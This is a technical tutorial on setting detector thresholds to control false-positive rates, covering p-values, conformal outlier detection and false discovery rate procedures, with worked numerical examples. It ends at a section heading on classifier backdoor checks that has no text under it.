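# Setting Detection Thresholds to Control False-Positive Rates

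## Scores, null distributions and the probability integral transform

A detector examines items, such as emails, photographs, computer log entries or whole machine-learning models, and raises an alarm over some of them. Most detectors compute a score that is higher the more suspicious an item looks, and raise the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem from designing the score, and it has a classical statistical solution. An operator who knows the distribution of scores on items that should not raise an alarm (the null distribution) can convert any score into a p-value between 0 and 1. If the alarm goes off whenever the p-value is below a cut-off, that cut-off equals the share of harmless items that will set it off. The conversion relies on a theorem called the probability integral transform.

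### Thresholds and error rates

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of target items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The nominal FPR is the rate the operator aims for, and the realised FPR is the rate the detector produces in use.

The right balance between missed anomalies and false alarms depends on the harm each does. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, compared only detectors that output scores instead of yes-or-no labels, because a factory can adjust the threshold on a score to suit its own case. Missing a paint bubble does little harm, but missing dangerous bacteria in food can put a customer in hospital. False alarms cause waste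 and downtime, and after enough of them the staff stop trusting the system.

The FPR of a raw rule such as "flag everything above 15" is unknown unless we know how harmless items score. Suppose harmless scores follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that the probability of a score above t is e^(−t/m). The rule then flags 0.7% of harmless items if the mean is 3, and 22% if the mean is 10.

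Even when detector scores run from 0 to 1, the same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, trained a range of AI-image detectors on one dataset of real and generated pictures and ran them all at a threshold of 0.5. LASTED flagged less than 0.05% of real images as generated, while EFFORT flagged between 52% and 59%.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. They plot TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from high to low, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC or AUC, is the probability that a random bad item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't measure performance at the single threshold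 a deployed detector uses. LASTED reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the hardest REALIS images but caught only 12% of the generated ones, because nearly all images of both kinds scored below 0.5.

The opposite failure is also possible. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined detectors of unusual events in surveillance video at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the detectors raised a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames at the study's rate of ten per second. Because of this risk, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, reports the FPR at 95% TPR alongside the AUROC. The same detector ranked best on both measures for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly.

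### The transform and the p-value

Let S be the score of a random harmless item, and let F(s) = P(S ≤ s) be its cumulative distribution function, the share of harmless items that score s or lower. If F is continuous, then U = F(S) is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning P(U ≤ u) = u for every u in that interval. This result is called the probability integral transform (PIT). Since F(s) is the percentile of s among harmless items, the result means that a random harmless item is equally likely to land at any percentile.

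The proof takes a few lines. Pick any u between 0 and 1, and let q be the smallest score with F(q) ≥ u. A continuous F has no jumps, so F(q) = u exactly. If S ≤ q, then F(S) ≤ u, because F never decreases. The converse can fail only if S lies above q on a stretch where F stays flat at the value u, and a flat stretch of F is a range of scores that harmless items have probability zero of receiving. The events F(S) ≤ u and S ≤ q therefore have equal probability, and

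P(F(S) ≤ u) = P(S ≤ q) = F(q) = u.

The smallest score at which F reaches a given probability is the generalised inverse of F at that probability. *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024) also uses this inverse to handle distribution functions with flat stretches.

For a detector the upper tail matters. The upper-tail p-value of an item with score s is

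p = 1 − F(s),

the probability that a random harmless item would score higher. If U is uniform then so is 1 − U, which means that harmless items have uniform p-values and a share α of them falls at or below α. The rule "flag when p ≤ α" thus has an FPR of exactly α. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, define a p-value by a slightly weaker property: under the null, P(p ≤ u) must not exceed u for any u. A p-value that satisfies this with room to spare is conservative. It keeps the FPR below the nominal rate and usually catches less.

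An operator can apply the rule without computing each p-value. The condition 1 − F(s) ≤ α is equivalent to F(s) ≥ 1 − α, which holds exactly when s is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the null distribution, the smallest score at which F reaches 1 − α. Flagging p-values at or below 1% is therefore the same as flagging scores at or above the 99th percentile of harmless scores. The p-value adds a common scale, so "1%" means the same thing for two detectors even if their raw scores are not comparable.

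If null scores are exponential with mean 1, the p-value of a score s is e^(−s), and setting it to 0.01 gives a threshold of ln 100 ≈ 4.605. If the bad items have exponential scores with mean 5, the detector catches e^(−4.605/5), or about 40%, of them.

The transform does not change how well the detector separates bad items from harmless ones. F never reverses the order of two scores, and it gives different scores the same value only where harmless items do not occur. Every comparison between a bad item and a harmless one therefore has the same result, and the AUROC stays the same. For a continuous null, the AUROC equals 1 minus the average p-value of the bad items. In the example, that average is 1/6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A p-value can also be valid but useless for detection. For example, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 without looking at the item is a valid p-value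 because it is uniform on harmless items, but flagging at 1% catches only 1% of the bad ones.

The guarantee holds only if the operator fixes the rule before seeing the scores. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that setting the cut-off equal to the observed p-value gives no control over false alarms. Choosing the tail after seeing the scores also breaks the guarantee. Covington and Miller (2026), in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, calculate that an analyst who looks at both U and 1 − U and keeps the smaller has a realised rate of 2α at a cut-off of α.

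### Tied and discrete scores

Many scores are counts or take only a few values. For these scores, F has jumps and the theorem fails. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (Habiger and Rudra, 2026) gives a small example in which each item is a coin tossed five times and the score is the number of heads. Harmless coins are fair, and the coins to be detected land heads 80% of the time. A fair coin gives five heads with probability 1/32 (3.1%) and four or more with probability 6/32 (18.75%). No threshold has an FPR between these two values, so none can give a rate of 10%.

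Using 1 − F(s) here raises the realised FPR to 18.75%, almost double the nominal 10%, because it leaves ties out of the tail. For a coin with four heads, 1 − F(s) equals the probability of five heads, 3.1%. This is below 10%, so the rule flags every coin with four or five heads.

The conservative remedy is to include ties by using G(s), the probability that a harmless item scores s or higher, as the p-value. Let s* be the lowest score for which G(s*) ≤ α. Because G never increases as s rises, a harmless item's score S satisfies G(S) ≤ α exactly when S ≥ s*. This happens with probability G(s*), which is at most α. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) gives an argument of this kind for any random variable, continuous or not. In the coin example, the 10% rule now flags only five heads, so its FPR is 3.1% and it catches 33% of the biased coins.

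The randomised transform recovers the lost ground. Draw V uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the item, and set

p = P(S > s) + V · P(S = s).

F jumps at each tied value, and V spreads the items that share the value evenly over that jump. The result is exactly uniform whatever the distribution of S. *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (2013) proves this for the lower-tail form. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses an equivalent formula, F(S) − V(F(S) − F(S−)), where F(S−) is the probability of a strictly lower score. A coin with four heads now gets a p-value between 3.1% and 18.75%, which falls below 10% with probability 0.44. The FPR is exactly 10%, and the TPR rises to 51%.

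With random tie-breaking, two runs on the same item can disagree, which is awkward when an alarm has consequences for someone. Habiger and Rudra reduce the role of chance by breaking ties with a rule fixed in advance. Four heads in five tosses can occur in five different orders, so an operator can decide beforehand to flag two of those orders, along with five heads. This rule needs no random draw and has an FPR of 3/32, or 9.4%, and a TPR of 49%.

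The mid p-value, a popular compromise, replaces V with one half. It is less conservative than G, but *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes that it is not a valid p-value for discrete scores. For example, five heads has a mid p-value of 1.6%, so a rule set at 2% flags it, but the actual false-positive rate is 3.1%.

The extreme case is a score with only two values. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model has memorised a passage, and in one version the score is whether the model reproduces the passage word for word. The model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token Wikipedia passages in its training data (a token is a word or part of one). The lowest FPR the test could certify for these passages was 1.84%, and because the score has only two values, the only stricter threshold is one that flags nothing.

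### Where the null distribution comes from, and how it goes wrong

So far we have taken F as given, but in practice an operator has to get it in one of three ways. The first is to assume that harmless scores follow a standard distribution, such as a normal or an exponential, then estimate its parameters from data and calculate the quantile. The second is to collect a reference sample of harmless items and use their scores as an estimate of the null distribution. Conformal p-values do this by ranking a new score among the reference scores. The third is to derive the null distribution from the detector's design. In watermark detectors, for example, a secret random key determines how unmarked text scores.

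Estimates from data can fail because the quantile that sets the threshold lies in the tail, where examples are scarcest. Among 100 harmless scores, only one, on average, exceeds the true 1% threshold. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest of the 100 has a 37% chance of a realised FPR above 1% and about a 5% chance of one above 3%. A formula fitted to the scores produces smoother estimates and can extend further into the tail than the data, but estimates there depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution than on the observed scores.

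More data cures that problem. It does nothing about the wrong population, where the examples behind the null differ from the harmless items the detector meets in use. Suppose the operator of the exponential detector has estimated a mean of 1 without error, and harmless scores in deployment have a mean of 1.5. The threshold of 4.605 then flags e^(−4.605/1.5), or 4.6%, of harmless items instead of 1%. The error is worse for stricter thresholds:

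| Nominal FPR | Threshold (null mean 1) | Realised FPR (true mean 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.303 | 21.5% |
| 1% | 4.605 | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 6.908 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.210 | 0.22% |

If the scores of bad items also grow by half, the ranking of all items stays the same, so the AUROC remains 0.83 even though false alarms at the old threshold more than quadruple. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies thresholds for rejecting doubtful car detections from laser scanners, distinguishes this kind of shift from a loss of separation between correct and wrong detections. Choosing a new threshold under the new conditions compensates for the shift, but a loss of separation lowers the best result that any threshold can give.

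In the REALIS experiments, for example, Gushchin and colleagues sorted images by an automatic attractiveness rating. The average FPR at the fixed threshold rose from 8.8% in the least attractive fifth to 16.0% in the most attractive fifth, while the AUROC, with each image generator weighted equally, stayed between 0.76 and 0.77. A threshold calibrated on plain snapshots would therefore flag too many polished photographs.

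One defence is to calibrate against the worst plausible null. Farzaneh and Simeone define the p-value for a set of candidate null distributions as the largest p-value under any of them. If the mean might be anything from 1 to 1.5, the 1% threshold rises to 6.908. This keeps the FPR at or below 1% across the range, but if the mean is actually 1, the FPR drops to 0.1% and the detector catches only 25% of bad items whose scores have mean 5, down from 40%.

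One can also check a null against fresh harmless items. Covington and Miller prove that the randomised transform gives a uniform output only if the distribution behind it is the true one, so any error in the null makes the p-values non-uniform. In the exponential example, 21.5% of harmless p-values would fall below 0.1, which a few hundred items are enough to reveal. But those items must come from the population the detector will face. Cooper and colleagues calibrate their memorisation test on passages the model cannot have seen, and they likewise require those passages to match the ones under test in source, format, length and whatever else affects the score.

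### The base rate

Even an exact FPR is a share of harmless items, and an operator who has to investigate alarms wants a different number, the share of alarms that are true. That share, the precision or positive predictive value, depends on how common bad items are. If a fraction π of all items is bad, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

If a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% screens a million items, of which 100 are bad, it catches 90 of the bad items and flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. For half of the alarms to be true, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless item in 11,000.

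Bad items are sometimes more common. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the formula to a stream in which 1% of the media are synthetic, and with the same two rates about 48% of alarms are true. Wheat and colleagues list a Bosch production line with faults in 0.6% of nearly 1.2 million examples, where 35% of alarms would be true at those rates.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true even if the detector misses nothing. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the share rises to two thirds, or 58% if the TPR is a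 more realistic 70%. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve an FPR that low, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm.

Equivalently, the odds that a flagged item is bad equal the odds that a random item is bad, multiplied by TPR/FPR. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for faulty citations, assumes that 2% of citations are bad and finds that 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. With these figures, a flag only about doubles the odds that a citation is bad. In the million-item example, TPR/FPR is 90. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would increase it to 100, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 900.

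## Outlier detection against a clean reference sample

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) studies how to use a sample of clean examples, called inliers, to get error guarantees when testing whether new items are outliers, meaning that they come from a different distribution. For example, a bank looking for card fraud has few frauds to learn from and no formula for how honest payments score, but it has a large number of honest payments. The method uses the scores of clean examples as the null distribution, assumes nothing about its shape, and works with almost any detector.

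### Ranking a new score

The operator splits the clean data at random into a training set and a calibration set, and trains a detector on the training set alone. In their tests on real data, Bates and colleagues mainly use an isolation forest, which cuts the data at random again and again and gives a high score to any item that a few cuts are enough to isolate. The operator then freezes the detector and scores the n calibration items. For a new item with score s, the conformal p-value is

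p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at or above an item's score s, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.5%, and a 1% rule flags the item. In the paper, low scores mark outliers, so p is based on the number of calibration scores at or below s instead.

The rule "flag when p ≤ α" is equivalent to a threshold on the raw score. For n calibration scores, let k be α(n + 1) rounded down. The rule flags an item when fewer than k calibration scores are at least as high as its score s, so the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, and s must be above it. With 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, k is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

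### Why the ranking gives a valid p-value

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration items and a new harmless item does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

Suppose that the new item is harmless and that no two scores tie. Rank its score together with the n calibration scores. By exchangeability the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. If it comes r-th from the top, r − 1 calibration scores lie above it and p = r/(n + 1). The p-value therefore takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with the same probability, and

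P(p ≤ α) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Ties do not raise the false-positive rate. If they were broken at random, every rank would again be equally likely. The formula counts every tied calibration score, so its p-value is never smaller than random tie-breaking would give.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself, which is one of the n + 1 items being ranked. Leaving it out and dividing by n makes the p-values too small. With 100 calibration scores and a 1% cut-off, the rule would then flag any item that ranked first or second among the 101, and the FPR would be 2/101, almost 2%. At a cut-off of 0.1%, it would still flag every item that scored above all the calibration scores, because its p-value would be zero. That happens to one harmless item in 101, about ten times the nominal rate.

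The added 1 keeps p from falling below 1/(n + 1). An item reaches this minimum when it outscores the whole calibration set, which a harmless item does with probability 1/(n + 1). A bank that can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 honest payments needs at least 9,999 calibration payments before its rule can flag anything.

The proof holds however good or bad the detector is, but it requires the detector to treat calibration items and new items the same way. Detectors often give lower scores to the items they trained on, so reusing training items for calibration would make new harmless items look extreme. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) lists five detectors in the PyOD software library that break the guarantee because they do not apply a fixed scoring function after training: COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF.

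Readings from a machine that is slowly wearing out are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. Exchangeability also fails if the reference sample contains undetected outliers or has a different mix of items from the mix encountered in use, although reweighting the calibration scores can correct some differences in the mix. The guarantee applies to harmless items as a whole, so one group of them can have a higher FPR than another unless the operator calibrates each group separately.

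### The realised rate for one calibration set

The proof establishes marginal validity, because its probability averages over both the new item and the random draw of the calibration set. If many operators each draw their own calibration set, their FPRs average α or less, but any one operator's FPR may be well above or below that average. Conditional validity means that the FPR stays at or below α for the particular calibration set an operator has.

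In principle, the gap between the average error rate and the rate for a particular dataset can be extreme. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example for full conformal prediction, a related method that refits its scores for every new item. In the example, the average error rate is α, as it should be, but the method errs on every future item for a share of datasets close to α and on hardly any for the rest. Splitting the data rules this out if the items are independent, because the realised FPR then follows a known distribution.

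That distribution follows from the probability integral transform. Let F be the true distribution function of harmless scores, and assume that it is continuous. For each calibration score Sᵢ, the tail probability Uᵢ = 1 − F(Sᵢ) is uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, and the chance that a new harmless item exceeds it is the tail probability at that point. The highest score has the smallest tail probability, so the realised FPR equals the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. For that number to lie close to x, one of the n must fall at x, k − 1 below it and n − k above it. Counting the ways to assign these roles gives the density

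n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) · x^(k−1) · (1 − x)^(n−k),

which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the marginal guarantee.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 1%, k is 1 and the threshold is the highest calibration score. The realised FPR exceeds x exactly when all 99 uniform numbers do, which has probability (1 − x)^99. For x = 2% this is 0.98^99, or 13.5%, so about one operator in seven gets at least twice the false alarms they planned for. The median realised rate is only 0.7%. Most operators do better than the nominal rate, and a minority do much worse. Larger calibration sets narrow the spread:

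| Calibration scores | Threshold for α = 1% | Central 95% of realised FPRs | Chance of exceeding 1.5% | Chance of exceeding 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.7% | 22% | 13.5% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

As Bates and colleagues note, the spread relative to α shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so it depends mainly on nα, the number of calibration scores expected beyond the threshold. An operator who wants the same relative precision at 0.1% as at 1% needs ten times as many clean examples.

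For an operator who has settled on one value of α, Angelopoulos and colleagues achieve conditional validity by choosing a stricter nominal level, so that the Beta distribution of the realised FPR puts only a small probability δ above the true target. With 1,000 calibration scores, a target of 1% and δ = 10%, the threshold has to move from the tenth-highest score to the sixth-highest. The realised FPR then exceeds the target for 6.6% of calibration sets, compared with 12.9% if the threshold were the seventh-highest score. With fewer than 230 calibration scores, no score is strict enough, because even the highest leaves more than a 10% chance that the realised FPR is above 1%.

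The Beta law for the conditional FPR needs independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose an operator has exactly 100 clean items, shuffles them, calibrates on 99 and tests the last. The order is random, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the 99 calibration items determine which item is left, and that item either exceeds the threshold or does not, so the conditional FPR is always 0 or 1.

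### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

Lowering α controls the false-positive rate at one cut-off chosen in advance. Procedures that screen many items often set the cut-off based on the p-values, so they require a guarantee that holds at every cut-off at once. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, a harmless item has probability at most t of getting an adjusted p-value at or below t, simultaneously for every t.

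The adjustment uses the same uniform numbers, sorted as U₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ U₍ₙ₎. Given the reference sample, a harmless item gets an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) or less with probability exactly U₍ᵢ₎. The adjustment replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with a bound bᵢ, where b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ are chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every U₍ᵢ₎ is at most bᵢ. This gives the guarantee because, whenever the bounds hold, a harmless item gets an adjusted p-value of bᵢ or less with probability at most bᵢ.

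Many sets of bounds qualify, and the choice determines how much detection power remains. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKWM) bound, a classical inequality for distribution functions, adds the same margin to every p-value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the margin is about 0.039, so no adjusted p-value can fall below about 0.04. Outlier detection depends on small p-values, and Bates and colleagues compare three sets of bounds that are tighter in that range.

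The Simes adjustment comes from a generalised form of the Simes inequality, a result about sorted uniform numbers. Writing h for n/2 and C(a, h) for the number of ways to choose h things from a, the bounds are

bᵢ = 1 − (δ · C(n + 1 − i, h) / C(n, h))^(1/h).

For i = 1 the ratio is 1 and b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n). With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to 0.46%, and a p-value of 2.5% rises to 3.8%. The correction increases the smallest p-values by the largest proportion. A 1% threshold on the adjusted p-values flags only items that score above the fourth-highest calibration score. The cutoff is the tenth-highest score for ordinary p-values and the sixth-highest for the correction at a single level.

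The asymptotic adjustment adds a margin proportional to the standard error of each estimated tail probability, multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly with n. It is about as tight as the Simes adjustment at the smallest p-value and tighter for moderate ones, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large n. The Monte Carlo adjustment takes the lower of the Simes curve and an asymptotic-type curve at each point. The second curve is tuned by simulating many sets of n uniform random numbers until the combined bounds hold with probability 1 − δ. This takes a few seconds even for n = 10,000 and gives a guarantee at finite n. When testing a single item with large n, the Monte Carlo adjustment leaves the effective level almost unchanged, while the Simes adjustment keeps it at or below about three quarters of the nominal level for any n.

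An operator can also use these bounds with raw scores instead of p-values. With probability 1 − δ, the FPR at every threshold simultaneously is at most bⱼ₊₁, where j is the number of calibration scores at or above that threshold. The operator can therefore look at the whole curve of bounds before picking a threshold, which ordinary p-values do not allow. With 1,000 calibration scores, the Simes bounds give 90% confidence that a threshold above all the scores has an FPR of at most 0.46%. In a simulated example with the same number of scores, Bates and colleagues found a threshold whose FPR is below 2.5% with the same confidence.

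### Screening many items with one calibration set

Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new item gets a smaller p-value than it should, so false alarms cluster. Suppose a 1% rule calibrated on 99 scores is applied to 100 harmless items. The expected number of false alarms is 1. If the p-values were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With a shared calibration set, at least one occurs exactly when a new item has the highest of all 199 scores, which has probability 100/199, or 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove more generally, in terms of prediction sets, that sharing a calibration set never raises the chance of at least one error above its value for independent tests. The average number of errors is unchanged, so batches with false alarms contain more of them on average.

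This bunching can invalidate a test that pools p-values. Fisher's combination test, a common way to check whether a batch of m items contains any outliers, adds up −2 ln p over the batch and rejects if the sum is improbably large for independent uniform p-values. Bates and colleagues show that the terms of this sum have a correlation of 1/(n + 2) for every pair of harmless items. Each correlation is small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, so the correlations together multiply the variance of the sum by about 1 + m/n. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the variance quadruples and the standard deviation doubles. The 5% cut-off, which should be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, is then only 0.82 standard deviations above it, and the test rejects a clean batch 20.5% of the time.

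That figure is an average over calibration sets, and for the worst tenth of them the error rate is at least 71.7%. The average error rate depends on the ratio m/n. For ten items tested against 1,000 calibration scores, the same formula gives 5.1%. For large batches, Bates and colleagues derive a corrected test that divides the sum's deviation from its mean by √(1 + m/n) before comparing it with the usual cut-off.

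For individual alarms, the usual target is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of harmless items among those flagged, counted as zero when the operator flags nothing. Like precision, it depends on how common outliers are, so a fixed FPR does not control it. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure adapts the cut-off to the batch. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values.

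If ten items are tested at α = 10%, the limits for the three smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If those p-values are 0.004, 0.022 and 0.027, and the rest are above 0.1, the second is above its limit but the third is below its own, so the procedure flags all three. The limits take the form αk/m because at most αk harmless items are expected to have p-values below that cut-off, which is a share α of the k flagged.

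Bates and colleagues prove that BH still controls the FDR when the p-values share a calibration set, although it can fail under some other kinds of dependence. Higher calibration scores raise all the p-values together and lower ones reduce them, which creates a form of positive dependence (positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS) under which BH is known to work. The FDR is at most α times the share of harmless items in the batch, so BH is stricter than necessary when outliers are common. Storey's correction estimates the share of harmless items from the large p-values and relaxes the limits to match. Positive dependence can invalidate the corrected procedure in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it remains valid for conformal p-values if the cutoff for "large" is one of the values these p-values can take.

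These results control the FDR on average over calibration sets. To see how individual operators fare, Bates and colleagues repeatedly split benchmark datasets into training, calibration and test sets, with up to 2,000 calibration items and 10% outliers in each test set. They ran BH with Storey's correction at a nominal FDR of 20%, once on ordinary p-values and once on p-values with the Monte Carlo adjustment at δ = 10%. The FDR columns below give the 90th percentile over splits, and the other columns give the average share of outliers caught.

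| Dataset | FDR, ordinary | FDR, adjusted | Caught, ordinary | Caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

On two other datasets, ALOI and Cover, the detector caught at most about 1% of outliers with either kind of p-value. On the five datasets in the table, the average FDR of the ordinary p-values was between 18.7% and 20.2%, close to the nominal rate, so the excess comes from unlucky splits. Protecting against those splits loses almost no detections when the detector separates outliers cleanly, as on Shuttle, but loses three quarters of the detections on Digits. Testing items in batches recovers some of the loss, but the operator learns only which batches contain outliers.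 With Fisher's test on batches of ten and a nominal FDR of 10%, the detector found 81% of the contaminated batches on Digits using adjusted p-values, compared with 97% using ordinary ones.

### Limits on what the method can detect

A valid procedure may flag nothing at all. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, ask when an operator with few detections should look for a better detector, and when the sizes of the calibration set and the batch already make detection impossible. The smallest p-value is 1/(n + 1), so BH can flag k items only if

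1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m.

With 1,000 calibration scores, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, BH must flag at least 10 items or none. If the batch contains ten outliers and a perfect detector ranks them above every clean item, BH flags all ten. If it contains five, BH can flag them only when at least five clean items also outscore the entire calibration set, so even a perfect detector catches an average of 3.1% of the outliers.

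Adding calibration data can slightly lower the ceiling before raising it. With five outliers in 1,000 items, the ceiling falls from 3.1% to 2.4% as the calibration set grows from 1,000 to 1,100, because harmless items become less likely to fill the missing top ranks. The ceiling reaches 33% at 1,998 scores and jumps to 100% at 1,999, where five items are enough. Random tie-breaking can make this limit less strict.

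Once the calibration set is large enough, the detector limits how many outliers can be caught, and AUROC is a poor predictor of which detector will do well. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration scores and 5% outliers in a batch of 1,000, two detectors both had an AUROC of 0.9, but BH caught 0.02% of the outliers with the first and 49.5% with the second. The second detector scored more of the outliers beyond nearly all inliers, which matters because the relevant p-value cut-off at this prevalence and α = 10% is about 0.5%.

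The same pattern appeared on real data. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested three detectors on eight datasets, with 2,000 calibration scores and five outliers in each batch of 100. Across the 24 combinations, the share of outliers caught had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the TPR at an FPR of 0.5%. An isolation forest on the Pendigits dataset had an AUROC of 0.970 and caught 4% of outliers, while a histogram-based detector on Satellite had an AUROC of 0.867 and caught 34%. Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 scores changed the share caught by at most 3.3 percentage points. With only 100 calibration scores, however, even a perfect detector could catch at most 2.6% of outliers.

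Whether BH flags an item also depends on the batch, even if the item's p-value stays the same. In a simulation with 2,500 calibration scores and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, BH caught a lone outlier 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% in a batch of 250. An operator must therefore decide which items to test together before seeing their p-values, because otherwise they could pick the batch that gives the result they want.

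Requiring conditional validity reduced detection far more in these tests than in those of Bates and colleagues. With the Simes adjustment at δ = 10% and 2,000 calibration scores, the median share of outliers caught across the 24 combinations fell from 10.3% to 0.7%. The adjustment did make the FDR exceed its nominal 10% less often, from a median of 37% of calibration sets across the combinations to at most 5% in any of them. Much of the difference in lost detection comes from how small the p-values must be in each design. Flagging 200 items out of 2,000 at an FDR of 20% requires p-values of 2% or less, where the adjustment is moderate. Flagging five out of 100 at 10% requires p-values of 0.5% or less, where the adjustment moves the threshold from the tenth-highest of 2,000 calibration scores to the fourth-highest. More clean data reduces the loss. In a simulation with 50 outliers in 1,000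 items, the adjustment cut the share caught from 56% to 0.1% with 1,000 calibration scores, but only from 61% to 48% with 5,000.

### Reusing scarce clean data

Splitting the data is a problem when clean examples are scarce, because it leaves fewer for training the detector and fewer for calibration, which raises the smallest possible p-value. Cross-conformal methods use every clean item for both training and calibration. The operator divides the n clean items into, say, ten folds and trains ten detectors, each on all folds but one. Each item gets its calibration score from the detector that did not train on it, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Leave-one-out versions use n folds of one item each. Bootstrap versions train detectors on random resamples and score each item with the detectors whose resamples omitted it.

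In the "plus" variants, the operator keeps all the detectors and compares each clean item with the new one under the same detector. To save computation, the other variants score the new item with one final detector trained on all the clean data. The exchangeability proof covers neither approach, because the detectors are trained on the clean items but never on the new one. The variants with a single final detector also depend on it behaving much like the detectors that produced the calibration scores.

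In practice, these methods can catch many more outliers than simple splitting while rarely exceeding the nominal FDR. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, compared them with splitting on eight datasets at a nominal FDR of 10%. On WBC, a dataset of 223 records, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 7% of outliers with a split and 59% with the ten-fold plus method, while the average FDR rose from 3.4% to 5.8%. On Satellite, with 6,435 records, the share caught rose only from 35.4% to 36.3%. Of 120 combinations of dataset, detector and resampling method, one clearly exceeded the nominal rate. On the Musk dataset, a bootstrap variant that needs less computation had an FDR of 18.9%, compared with 7.6% for the corresponding plus variant. These results are encouraging for the plus variants but cover only eight datasets. An operator who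 needs a guarantee still has to split the data or find a proof for the particular detector.

The Python package nonconform offers most of these options. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe version 1.0.2, which wraps existing detectors, computes conformal p-values from a split or by resampling, and applies BH. It can also calibrate a detector already in service, given a fresh set of clean items. By default its p-values are marginally valid, and the user has to request the Simes, Monte Carlo or asymptotic adjustment. In the package's introductory example, an isolation forest on the Shuttle data with 1,000 calibration items has an FDR of 18% at a nominal 20% and catches 99% of the outliers, though Shuttle is an unusually easy dataset. Another option replaces the ranks with a smooth estimate of the null distribution. This removes the lower limit on p-values, but the estimated tail depends on the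 smoothing method, and the finite-sample guarantee no longer applies.

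## Backdoor checks that compare a classifier's classes with one another

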